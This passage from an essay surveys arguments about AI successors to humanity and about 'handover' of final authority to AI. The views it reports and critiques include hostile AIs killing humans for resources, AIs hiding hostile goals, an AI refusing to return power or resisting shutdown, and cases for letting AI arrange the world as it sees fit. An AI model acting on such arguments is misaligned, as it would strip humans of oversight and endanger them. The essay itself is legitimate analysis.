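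- The benefits to digital minds can add up to more than the deaths of all humans, with no upper limit or special value of humanity to prevent it.
- Digital minds would in fact get more out of the resources than humans do, even after counting the suffering and risk of a takeover.

To justify killing humans to make room for digital minds that don't exist yet, the AI must also believe that creating happy beings can make up for killing existing ones. Many people reject this. They think it is good to make people happy but don't think a murderer can make amends by having children. An AI that agreed with them would not kill anyone to make room for new minds. But if trillions of digital minds already existed and needed the energy, it might still kill humans for their sake.

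Some moral theories could also lead an AI to kill for reasons unrelated to resources, as in Häggström's case of lives that contain more pain than pleasure. Under other theories, the AI would protect people's lives but still be hostile. If justice requires equal shares for 8 trillion digital minds, an AI that enforced it would dispossess humans against their will. An AI that thought people's welfare mattered more than their freedom might keep them healthy but make every important decision for them.

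All of this assumes that the AI's makers succeeded in giving it the morality they meant to. If they failed, it could be hostile even though the true morality forbids it. They might install hedonism when there are in fact rights against killing, or train the AI to write essays that moral philosophers admire without making it care about morality. An AI with the correct moral theory could also get the facts wrong. For example, if total hedonism is true, a hedonist AI that wrongly believes some kind of computer chip can feel joy could kill everyone to make room for more of those chips.

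## What would make a successor worth having

An AI could treat every being fairly and still do nothing interesting with the universe, which would disappoint some successionists. They care more about what kind of being should inherit the future than about how it would treat the beings already here.

### Daniel Faggella's worthy successor

The best-known proposal comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research and publishing firm Emerj and hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity. He thinks developers should aim to build a "worthy successor". He defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life", according to a WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

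This definition doesn't explain why anyone should gladly step aside, but Faggella's own writing does give a reason. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him describing a being that would be more capable and intelligent than humanity as a whole, better at surviving, and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value. "Subsequently" suggests that Faggella thinks greater moral value follows from greater powers. That is an odd thing to believe about people, since a chess grandmaster doesn't matter more than a beginner, nor a dictator more than his subjects.

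But Faggella requires a successor to have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis, which he discussed in an interview with Wright (2026) in *AI After Us*. Biologists coined "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell keeps rebuilding the parts it is made of. Faggella uses it more broadly, for a mind's capacity to sustain itself, extend its abilities and keep finding new things to value.

These requirements rule out several successors that other people have worried about. An unconscious AI that covered the galaxy with factories would fail, however clever it was. Bostrom's hedonium would also fail, because matter that feels the same bliss forever never discovers anything. But a conscious AI that killed everyone and then spent billions of years inventing new kinds of music might well pass, because neither requirement concerns how the AI treats others.

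Faggella doesn't welcome whatever AI arrives first. According to WIRED, he called the race to build advanced AI reckless and said his movement was, if anything, in favor of slowing AI down so that it goes in the right direction. He has also drawn a three-by-three matrix of political positions on AI, which he discussed on London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*. One axis is the future people want, and the other is how they would get there. So a person could want posthuman minds to inherit the universe and also want governments to strictly control who builds them.

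He is less definite about what would happen to humans. He said on Sutner's podcast that humanity would probably "fade out" soon after human-level AI arrives, and that people wouldn't have much control over this. He hoped they could at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". He seems to prefer a gentle ending, but his definition of worthiness doesn't require one.

### Potentia and fairness

Faggella calls the powers he cares about *potentia*, a Latin word he takes from the 17th-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza thought that everything strives to go on existing, and potentia is its power to act and to keep existing. Faggella finds it in everything that helps living things survive, from shells and claws to language and love. As life evolved, it gained new powers, and these brought new things worth caring about.

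If evolution had stopped with sea snails, the universe would have no friendship, music or mathematics, and no snail could have known what was missing. Faggella thinks humans may be in the same position, with most of what is valuable still undiscovered and beyond their understanding. Vox reported that at his September 2025 symposium in New York, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further, people should consider letting it.

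The argument makes it plausible that there are good things humans can't imagine. But it doesn't show that more capable minds will mostly produce good things, since evolution also produced torture and factory farms. Snails gained nothing from music, and people have eaten some species of abalone, a kind of sea snail, nearly to extinction.

This is where Faggella's proposal differs most from impartial morality. Suppose one AI shares the world's resources fairly among humans, animals and digital minds, and life goes on much as it does now, only more pleasantly. Another AI takes nearly everything from them and uses it to discover a thousand new kinds of experience, each as far beyond music as music is beyond what a snail can experience. Someone who believes in rights or fair shares would prefer the first AI. A hedonist would prefer whichever world contains more pleasure, even if it was the same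 pleasure repeated a trillion times. Someone who mainly wants potentia to grow has a reason to prefer the second AI even if its world contains no more pleasure.

Some people would go further and drop the requirement of fairness, because it may be a human preoccupation. A reader of *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* looked for values that didn't depend on being human and settled on considering the interests of all sentient beings, then wondered whether even that was too human-centered. Perhaps it is, but people who drop that requirement lose one of their main reasons to expect a successor to spare them.

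Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, raises a more basic objection. She thinks value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans, so she asks to whom the successor would be more valuable. This gives people a reason to stand up for themselves. But a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life would presumably be valuable to it. Her objection is therefore stronger against the claim that humans should gladly step aside than against the claim that an AI's life could be worth living.

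### What happens when an AI maximizes one measure

It is hard to say exactly what a successor should produce more of. The essay *Alignment and succession* criticizes versions of successionism whose goal is to maximize a single quantity, such as complexity or entropy.

One standard measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. The string "01" repeated a million times has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. Shakespeare's plays have more, but an ordinary compression program can still shrink them to less than half their size, because English is full of patterns. Random noise has no such patterns, and its complexity is almost always close to the maximum, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. An AI that wanted as much complexity as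 possible would therefore replace Shakespeare's plays with random noise.

Maximizing entropy would go wrong in a similar way. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from the outside. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, there is only one way for all of them to be in the left half, but there are about 10²⁹ ways for 50 of them to be in each half. Entropy is highest when the gas has spread out evenly. Living things have to keep their molecules in very unlikely arrangements, so an AI that maximized entropy would eventually have to break living things down. Maximizing order would be no better, because the most orderly thing an AI could make is something like a perfect crystal near absolute zero.

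One reader of *Alignment and succession* agreed that people should be extremely skeptical if their math implies they should make a uniform gas cloud. But he pointed out that a successionist needn't maximize anything. He imagined that someone might one day see "Claude 17", a future version of Anthropic's AI model, as more compassionate, intelligent and poetic than any child they could have, and let it carry on as their descendant. That person would be choosing a particular individual, as adoptive parents do, rather than applying a formula.

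A defender of Faggella could similarly reply that potentia is a process in which living things gain new powers and find new things to value, so there is no number for an AI to push to its limit. Static wouldn't qualify as potentia because it doesn't live, learn or value anything. Likewise, nobody judges a literature by its word count or thinks the solution is a better count.

This reply deals with the gas cloud, but it makes worthiness hard to test. Developers trying to build a worthy successor would have to compare designs, and an AI that cared about potentia would have to choose between actions that promote different kinds of it. Both need a way to tell which option is better. If they use a score, an AI can exploit the score's flaws. For example, the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues would rule out static but not an endless series of new bioweapons. Without a score,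 someone has to judge which option is better.

### Cosmic alignment

Faggella held two symposia on worthy successors in 2025. The first took place in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge and drew about 100 people, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Samuel attended the second, in New York, where she met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that advise the US government on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella and told the audience that AI could simply remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella congratulated him on his courage in coming.

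According to WIRED, the writer Ginevra Davis, who spoke in San Francisco, warned that it might be impossible to translate human values into a machine. She proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, in which an AI would look for deeper and more universal values that nobody has discovered yet. This resembles Bostrom's AI that finds out what is right and does it, though Bostrom also planned for the possibility that there is nothing to find.

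Davis makes a fuller case in "The Silicon Man", her essay for Arena Magazine. She suggests that building superintelligence may be the meaning of human life, in the sense that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's beak. In her account, silicon is ideal for digital minds, but computer chips can't form on their own. Carbon-based life can, and it eventually produced humans, who can make chips, so she sees humans as a necessary step toward digital minds.

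Some purposes are nothing to be proud of. Davis borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. That would explain what humans are for, but few people would find it inspiring. She thinks a satisfying meaning of life must be cosmic in scale, personal enough to matter to ordinary people, and good. Superintelligence is clearly cosmic. She argues that it is also personal, because developers train AI on trillions of words that people wrote, and some trace of nearly everyone who has posted online would survive in it. The AI researcher who told Samuel that he could accept human extinction gave much the same reason.

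However, an AI could learn a great deal from human writing without caring about the people who wrote it. So the argument depends on whether the superintelligence would be good.

Davis argues that building superintelligence isn't a mistake, whether or not anything really matters. If something does matter, she says, it must be part of the universe and discoverable from many perspectives, so silicon minds should be able to find it too. If nothing does, people lose nothing of value even when an AI turns the universe into paperclips.

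Davis leaves out the possibility that things matter because of the beings who care about them. A child's pain may matter because of what it is like for the child, even if it appears in no law of physics and would not move a paperclip maximizer. Davis writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, at 17, wanted to build superintelligence so that it could discover what was right, and that he later decided there was no goodness to discover. But in his later writings, he says that some things really are good, and that an AI could understand this perfectly well and not care. If he is right, people could lose everything of value by taking Davis's bet.

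The philosopher Michael Johnson, who also spoke in San Francisco, was more cautious. According to WIRED, he thinks that if all value lies in consciousness, it is dangerous to build AI before anyone understands consciousness, because people might enslave an AI that can suffer or entrust the future to one that can't.

### What Faggella's guests want

Faggella has interviewed more than two dozen people about worthy successors for The Trajectory, and they disagree widely. Robin Hanson's episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive", while Stephen Wolfram's is about whether there is such a thing as a successor. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer appeared in *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* (2025), but joy isn't one of Faggella's two requirements.

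The British astronomer Martin Rees comes closest to agreeing with the host. According to the summary of The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian evolution and minds that design their own successors. He thinks the real tragedy would be missing the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing the human species. But the episode's title makes stepping aside conditional on the AI being conscious. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies machine consciousness, called her own episode "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". If she is right to separate the two, an AI could be intelligent enough to replace humans without being conscious.

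In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, treats the successor as a whole civilization that grows wiser. People would use AI as a tool to think more clearly and do better philosophy, and it would not replace them. Such a society might decide centuries from now to create posthuman minds, but it would understand much more about what it was doing. This is hard to call successionism, because humans would still be part of the successor.

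The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with Faggella about whether people could understand a successor's morality. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson recalls that Faggella expected an advanced AI's values to be as incomprehensible to people as human values are to a sea snail, and thought people should make peace with this. Aaronson replied that every thriving civilization might discover the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would want to be treated, just as they all discover that 5 is a prime number. In reply to a reader, he pointed out that complex numbers may be part of the basic structure of reality even though humans are the only animals known to understand them.

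Faggella answered in the comments that the Golden Rule is probably "a mammalian thing". He expected minds thousands of times greater than ours to have many ways of dealing with friends and enemies that no human could understand. He hoped Aaronson was right, because a universal moral truth might protect people from AI, but he wasn't optimistic.

Aaronson also said that if the successors' morality is utterly alien, he can't have any preferences about their future and would just enjoy life while he can. This is a problem for Faggella's definition of a worthy successor as one that people would gladly prefer to have in charge. If its values are as far beyond them as ethics is beyond a snail, it is hard to see what they could base that preference on. Faggella could say that people should judge a successor by whether it is conscious and growing, without trying to understand its values, just as parents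 can tell that a daughter is thriving even if they don't understand her job. But a successor could be conscious and growing and still harm others.

Aaronson suggests that humans may be special because nobody can copy them, predict them perfectly or rewind them to an earlier state. Ordinary digital minds would lack this property, since a developer can restore one from a backup. On this view, a universe full of copyable minds might lack something important even if those minds were brilliant and kind.

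The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected with a story. A scientist kidnaps a baby called Alice, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has prepared and recorded, and returns her. Alice grows up, marries Bob and has children. The scientist could still copy her using the record, which he keeps in his lair. Kosoy asks whether Bob should stop regarding Alice as a person if he finds out, and whether he could make her a person by blowing up the lair. Aaronson had already told Kosoy that he would change his view if empirical findings undermined it. But the story doesn't rely on any new findings, and most people would probably think that Alice had mattered all along.

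### Sympathy for an AI and trust in its goals

Paul Christiano had discussed successors in more detail several years before these interviews, in a 2018 post called *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He started by distinguishing between an AI that is a moral patient, which it would be wrong to make suffer, and an AI with goals that people would be glad to see it achieve. Many successionists overlook this distinction, but an AI can have either property without the other. For example, a conscious AI that wanted to cover the galaxy in parking lots would deserve kindness, but that wouldn't be a good reason to let it carry out its plan.

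*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's remark that many people feel they should be happy for their "AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". He thought this feeling came from comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations would be just as accurate. People who picture digital children making strange art among the stars could instead picture an automated PepsiCo expanding across the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He thought neither comparison was very accurate and that an analogy couldn't settle the matter.

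Christiano also worried that companies would design AIs to attract sympathy. If an automated PepsiCo were better than most humans at seeming human, anyone who refused to trust it with the future would look like a monster. People can also make the opposite mistake and mistreat AIs that really can suffer. He advised being kind to AIs while remaining uncertain about them, and deciding separately whether to put them in charge.

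Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if handing it the universe would be better than taking a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that the average unaligned AI would do much worse. He estimated that the flourishing of unaligned AIs on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value that people lose by failing at alignment, though he said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

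Christiano asked whether humans would approve of what the AI did with all the other stars and galaxies, and he set aside what would happen to people on Earth. An AI could therefore meet his definition and still be hostile to humans.

### A civilization in a simulation

Some of Christiano's colleagues thought that no unaligned AI could be a good successor, so he described one that might be. In his example, developers simulate the Earth and rerun evolution as often as necessary until it produces an intelligent species with a civilization slightly less mature than ours. Then they show these beings the real world and hand them control of it.

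Christiano compared the simulated beings to aliens. Humans mistreating the people of another star would make him uncomfortable for the same reasons as one country mistreating another. If evolution could as easily have produced the aliens as us, it is hard to say why our civilization has a better claim to the universe than theirs.

He then gave an argument from cooperation. Suppose that every civilization in the universe faces a 10 percent risk of extinction from building its own AI, but that handing its planet over to a simulated civilization is safe, because simulated beings think faster and don't have to worry about asteroids or plagues. If every civilization did this, each would lose its home and gain another inside some other civilization's computers. None would go extinct, and on average they would have no less than before.

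The trouble is that some civilizations would accept a planet and never give one up. Christiano called civilizations that are willing to hand over "nice" and the others "mean". Suppose there are 100 planets, half of them nice and half mean, and that simulations produce both kinds equally often. These made-up numbers show what happens:

| What nice civilizations do | Planets nice ones control | Planets mean ones control | Dead planets |
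|---|---|---|---|
| Build their own AI | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Hand over to any simulated civilization | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to nice ones | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Handing over their world to any beings they simulate is a disaster for the nice civilizations, but they do better than before if they test the beings first. Developers control the simulation, so they can give the beings a chance to hand over a world of their own and watch what they do.

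The argument depends on an unusual view of decision-making. Humans handing over their planet wouldn't cause distant aliens to do the same, so it makes sense as self-interest only if humans should choose as though they were choosing for every civilization that reasons in the same way. Some philosophers accept this view, but nobody has a complete formal theory of it. One reader of the post made the problem clearer, without solving it, by suggesting that civilizations be treated as points in a network, each with some probability of passing control to each of the others, going extinct or building an aligned AI. The question would then be how each civilization should divide its probability among these outcomes.

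Another reader objected that Christiano had described an aligned AI without admitting it. The reader argued that if people would rather hand the universe to this civilization than accept a 10 percent risk of extinction, they must expect it to do roughly what they would want. It then shares their values, and it doesn't matter whether those values came from an engineer or from evolution.

Under Christiano's own definition of alignment, though, the simulated civilization isn't aligned, because it isn't *trying* to do what humans want. Unlike an aligned AI, it wouldn't change its plans if humans changed their minds about the future. The cooperation argument also doesn't require it to share human tastes, so it could fill the galaxy with things people find baffling, as long as it is the kind of civilization that cooperates. The objection is more convincing against the claim that people could be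 glad about an AI whose goals have *nothing* in common with theirs.

Passing Christiano's test also doesn't guarantee that the new civilization would be kind to humans. Beings who would hand over their own world to save their kind from extinction might still think the humans they replaced had no further claim to the Earth. Developers would have to test for this kindness as well.

Christiano regarded this as a backup plan. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he thought they should build an aligned one if they could, because it would give them time to work out what they wanted. They could still create another kind of mind later if they decided it should inherit the universe, but they couldn't take the universe back if they chose the wrong successor.

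### Matthew Barnett's argument for neutrality

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people have exaggerated how much they would lose with an unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible over the long run. This person doesn't prefer happy humans to happy AIs, so alignment is valuable to them only if aligned AIs would produce more happiness than unaligned ones, and Barnett can't find a clear reason to expect that.

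An aligned AI does what people want, and most people don't want to fill the universe with happy beings. They want comfortable lives and healthy families. Barnett argues in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that getting an AI to do what people want is a different goal from getting good things done. An unaligned AI might not want to maximize happiness either, but then it would be no worse than humans in this respect. It might even be more utilitarian than they are.

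Someone might reply that humans are certainly conscious and that AIs may not be. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that unaligned AIs would be conscious. This alone would make their future less valuable, but Barnett answers that they might make up for it by being more conscious than humans or more interested in creating happiness. A simple calculation shows how little it might take. Let a be the share of resources that humans would spend on creating happy lives, and u the share that unaligned AIs would spend if they are conscious. If everything else is equal, the unaligned future is better when

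0.7 × u > a

If humans would use 1 percent of the universe for this, unaligned AIs would have to use just over 1.4 percent, and if humans would use half, the AIs would have to use more than 71 percent. Barnett's point is that nobody knows either share. The calculation also leaves out suffering, and a civilization that ran trillions of miserable digital workers could be worse than an empty universe.

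One critic replied that Barnett pays too much attention to what people buy now. In a very rich future, most beings may exist because somebody deliberately created them, rather than because the economy needed their work. What people would choose after long reflection then matters most, and the critic expected reflection to make them more altruistic. A small minority of altruists could make a huge difference if everyone else were content with a single solar system each. Unaligned AIs might reflect too, but nobody knows what values they would start with, so there is less reason to expect them to end up caring about happiness.

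Barnett replies to arguments like this that people tend to imagine unaligned AIs with alien or random goals, although real ones would learn from human data and might pick up many human concerns. This seems true of current models to some degree. But the AI that matters here has taken control of the future against people's wishes. Taking control that way would be some evidence that it hadn't learned to care very deeply about others, and an AI that hadn't would be less likely to use its galaxies to make them happy.

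Barnett finds alignment close to neutral only from the viewpoint of total utilitarianism over cosmic timescales, in which the eight billion people alive today are a tiny fraction of the lives at stake. If he is right, an unaligned AI could kill everyone and still be as valuable, by that standard, as an aligned one. He says the case for alignment is much clearer for anyone who cares about preserving the human species or about the people alive today.

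### Scott Alexander's tests

Scott Alexander sets more demanding tests in his 2024 essay *Should The Future Be Human?* Like Faggella, he begins with consciousness. He sees little point in AIs filling the universe if they feel nothing, and he doesn't assume that consciousness comes automatically with intelligence.

Alexander would also find it easier to accept successors who were recognizably individuals. Humans are separate people who can love, argue with and surprise one another, but AIs might merge into one enormous mind, or exist as billions of identical copies that share all their memories. Faggella's two traits don't include individuality, so a single conscious mind the size of a galaxy could be worthy in his sense, though it would have no friends, even if its life were wonderful in other ways.

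Alexander also asks whether AIs would care about things like art, science and philosophy. Almost any goal would probably lead an AI to some of these interests. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would study physics because that would help it make paperclips. Other interests may be accidents of human evolution. People may enjoy music because of some quirk in how their brains developed, and an AI without that quirk could excel at everything it needed to do without enjoying music. Faggella might call it parochial to worry about this, because successors could have pleasures far better than music, but they might also have nothing to replace it.

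Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default, because humans who merged with much faster machines would soon have little to contribute. Similarly, a chess player who teams up with a modern chess program mostly hinders it.

Even if the AIs passed all these tests, Alexander would still object to their taking the Earth by force, for the same reasons he would object to an alien invasion. This condition concerns how the successors come to power, while his others concern what they are like. It is also the only one that would protect people who are alive now. Derek Shiller's plan for replacing humanity also rules out force, but Faggella's traits and Christiano's gamble don't.

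### Valuable successors and hostile ones

Whether a successor would be valuable is therefore a different question from whether it would be hostile to humans. All four combinations are possible, at least in principle:

| | Not hostile to humans | Hostile to humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuable** | Conscious AIs explore the galaxy, make art and leave the Earth to the people who live there | The same AIs first kill everyone to get the Earth's metals |
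| **Not valuable** | An unconscious AI fills distant galaxies with factories but keeps a promise to leave humans alone | An unconscious AI turns humans and everything else into paperclips |

People mostly agree about AIs that are both valuable and peaceful, and about paperclip maximizers, which are neither. Their views on succession show in how they compare the other two cases. In the first, eight billion people are killed, and a magnificent civilization then lasts for billions of years. In the second, those people and their descendants can live safely, but nearly all of the universe goes to machines that feel nothing.

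A total utilitarian would have to choose the magnificent civilization, because it contains so many more happy lives. Someone who wanted only the growth of potentia would have the same reason to choose it. Alexander's argument about the aliens supports the opposite choice, since their superior culture doesn't give them a right to kill anyone. Rees may find the choice hard, because he doesn't think losing the human species would be the real tragedy, but people can believe that and still oppose murder.

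Developers are unlikely to face such a clear choice, because they won't know which of these successors they are building. Consciousness is very hard to detect from the outside, and an AI with hostile goals has a reason to hide them. People might step aside for an AI they think is magnificent when it actually feels nothing and wants their metals.

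## Handing control to an AI while humans live on

Handover means deliberately giving final authority over the future to an AI that people judge trustworthy, so it is a control succession. Its supporters still count humans among the beings whose lives matter, and they want humans to live on, preferably in comfort, under an AI that cares about them.

Scott Alexander defended the idea in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on "handoverism", Alexander takes successionism to mean that AI should rule the Earth even if it steamrolls human interests. Handoverists still put human interests first but think aligned AIs might serve those interests better than human rulers would. Alexander finds this plausible. Many people use "successionism" more broadly, to include anyone who is happy for AI to replace humans as rulers, however kind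 the AI is.

### How handover differs from the three aims

A handover settles who has the final say but not what the AI should want. Supporters of self-directed AI want it to pursue goals that people didn't set, but handoverists usually want developers to choose its goals very carefully. A morally aligned AI gives humans no special weight, while the AI Alexander has in mind would side with them. People might also keep an AI under strict limits for decades before they trusted it enough to hand over control, and someone who objects to limits would not accept that.

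Handover is harder to distinguish from ordinary alignment. Suppose people hand power to an AI, and twenty years later nearly everyone wants it back. An AI that is intent-aligned with humanity would return the power, because it would still be trying to do what people want. An AI that people had told to use its own judgment might refuse because it expected them to govern badly. It might do so out of real concern for them, as a daughter might refuse to return the car keys to a father who can no longer see well.

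### Scott Alexander's five versions

Parekh lists five versions of handover from Alexander's essay: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalist AI alludes to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the principles of Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and later let civilians govern again. President Claude is named after Anthropic's AI model. Night Watchman refers to the night-watchman state, which in political philosophy only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

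The table takes each institution in its usual form. It is an interpretation of the names, not Alexander's own specification.

| Version | What the AI does | Who can overrule whom | Can humans undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Lets humans govern, but removes governments that violate founding principles | Humans decide ordinary matters, and the AI overrules them on the principles | Only if the AI accepts that ending its role is consistent with the principles |
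| President Claude | Heads the government | Legislators and courts can overrule the AI | Yes, at the next election |
| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs debate and pass laws | A majority of the AIs overrules everyone else | Only if humans elect the members or keep a veto |
| Night Watchman | Stops violence, theft and fraud | The AI overrules anyone who uses force, and humans decide the rest | Not by force, and perhaps not at all |
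| God | Arranges everything | Nobody can overrule the AI | Only if the AI chooses to step down |

An AI that interferes very little can still be hard to remove. The night watchman would leave people alone almost all the time, but it might treat an attempt to switch it off as the kind of violence it exists to prevent. Voters could dismiss President Claude, even though it would set taxes and command the army.

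A legal power to overrule an AI may also do little in practice. Turkish civilians eventually ended the army's control of politics, but the generals weren't much cleverer than the politicians. A superintelligent president might win every election without cheating, by being more persuasive than any human opponent.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Alexander seems to prefer the last version. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". He suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Letting it choose "for itself" would also give it some of the freedom that supporters of self-directed AI want. After that instruction, an AI that started out caring about humans would answer to nobody. The outcome for humans would then depend on whether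 its concern for them lasted.

### Handover as the least bad option

Some people accept handover reluctantly. An employee of a big AI lab told Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, that handover was "not my preferred outcome". He couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought handover was much better than everybody dying. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the labs supports some version of handover, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is one person's impression from conversations, not the result of a survey.

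Teslo calls the proposal *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. In it, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, recommends its scenario as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

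During the delay, the two countries would ban rapid automated AI research, publish what their frontier research centers were doing, and let several companies in several countries reach similar abilities. They would keep progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could use kill switches to destroy the other's new computing power. The handover would come at the end, in 2040.

The delay would give people ten more years to find out whether an AI deserved their trust. But the kill switches protect the governments from each other and may not protect people from the AI after the handover, because a superintelligence with final authority could decide whether anybody kept a switch.

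In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes handover but thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. Human control might be unstable because people decide more slowly than AI. If one army waits an hour for a general to approve each decision and its enemy's AI decides in a second, the first army has a strong reason to stop asking the general. Competing companies have a similar reason to stop asking their managers.

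Mowshowitz discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep ahead of misaligned ones. Barak's plan requires a cap on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz says that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. But *AI 2040* has a similar problem, because it needs governments to enforce a ten-year delay. Governments that could enforce that delay might be able to extend it, and they would then be under less pressure to hand control to an AI.

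### AIs that revise their values

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more enthusiastic case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post written during a stay at Forethought. The post argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, and that these AIs should change their values when they find good moral arguments. A reader could accept either claim without the other.

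The case for handing control to an AI is that it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than humans. Developers can aim for kindness when they train an AI, whereas nobody aimed for it when humans evolved. Superintelligence will raise very difficult questions, such as how to divide up outer space without wasting most of it on competition, and some of them may need answers faster than any human can give them.

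Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that reflect because preserving today's values might preserve terrible mistakes. Philosophers disagree, for example, about when it is good to create more people. Totalists count all welfare, so they think a trillion new people with a welfare of 5 each add 5 trillion to the value of the world. Critical-level theorists think a new life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the threshold is 10, the same trillion people make the world worse by 5 trillion. A civilization that settled on the wrong theory could therefore fill the galaxy with lives it should not have created.

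The post compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, AIs follow the correct moral values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain between reasonable moral theories. An unguided world is more like today's, in which nobody directs most resources toward any moral goal. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that an unguided world has less than 10 percent of the value of a compromise world, which has less than 10 percent of the value of an optimal one.

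These guesses do a great deal of work. If an unguided world is worth 1, an optimal one is worth more than 100. A handover with a 2 percent chance of an optimal world and a 98 percent chance of a worthless one would then be better than leaving humans in charge. Few people would want to take that bet with their children's lives, which is a reason to be careful with the scale. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose taking it either, and would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that meet these conditions:

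- There is strong evidence that they aren't scheming, from their behavior when they could misbehave or from inspecting how they work inside.
- They are good at moral philosophy and want to find the truth.
- They are willing to change their values, and don't try to lock in the ones they have.
- Their preferences are otherwise stable, unlike those of current models.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions people give them, and immensely more intelligent than humans before they make most decisions.
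- They have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example by running a company.

The conditions are sensible, but two of them conflict. A test shows what an AI does with the values it has now. If people then want the AI to revise those values, the test is less useful for predicting what it will do in a hundred years. An AI could run a company honestly in 2040, become convinced of hedonism in 2060 and want to turn its customers into beings that feel more pleasure. Keeping its values fixed would make the test more informative, but it would also prevent the moral progress that the handover is supposed to bring.

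Handover could be gradual. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights, after which they would come to make nearly all decisions because of their numbers. The post compares this to each generation gradually taking over from the last, and compares handover more generally to electing representatives. But humans, once outnumbered, couldn't dismiss the digital minds the way voters can dismiss their representatives.

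### What if the AIs' conclusions seem alien?

AIs that followed moral arguments wherever they led might create a world that people found horrible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change a lot over thousands of years anyway and that a human-run future may be far from ideal, so a handover only has to do better than that. This is a fair point, but people accept new values as they go along when the change comes through argument and experience, whereas a superintelligence might make the change for them in an afternoon.

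Another reply is that if something is objectively valuable, people should want it even when it seems strange, and if nothing is, reflective AIs would work out an improved version of human values. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that after reflection 50 percent of people become totalists, 20 percent become critical-level theorists, and 30 percent adopt a person-affecting view, on which creating happy people doesn't in itself make the world better. The AI would then act as if these groups held seats in a parliament in those proportions.

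Here handover comes very close to morally aligned AI. Alexander's handoverist looks for the ruler that would be best for humans, while Bentham's Bulldog looks for one that would find out what is good, and says that on standard views people should go with objective value if it conflicts with human wishes. If the AIs discovered that humans should give up the Earth, Alexander's ruler would have a reason not to act on this, while the reflective AIs might act on it. So people who agree on handing over control may want rulers that would treat humans very differently.

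Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise, in which current human values govern the region around the Earth and the AIs use distant space to produce as much value as possible. This resembles Bostrom's Milky Way preserve and has a similar weakness, since the AIs might decide that the region around the Earth was wasted on humans. The condition against locking in values makes this weakness worse, because an AI that must stay open to changing its mind about everything could change its mind about the deal too. Making the deal permanent would require locking in at least one value.

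### Consent, democracy and self-determination

Teslo objects to handing control to an AI even if it is benevolent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean once an AI set humanity's direction, or when most of humanity would get to consent. In her view, people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer directed. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and asks how people would remain useful to one another if machines did all the work.

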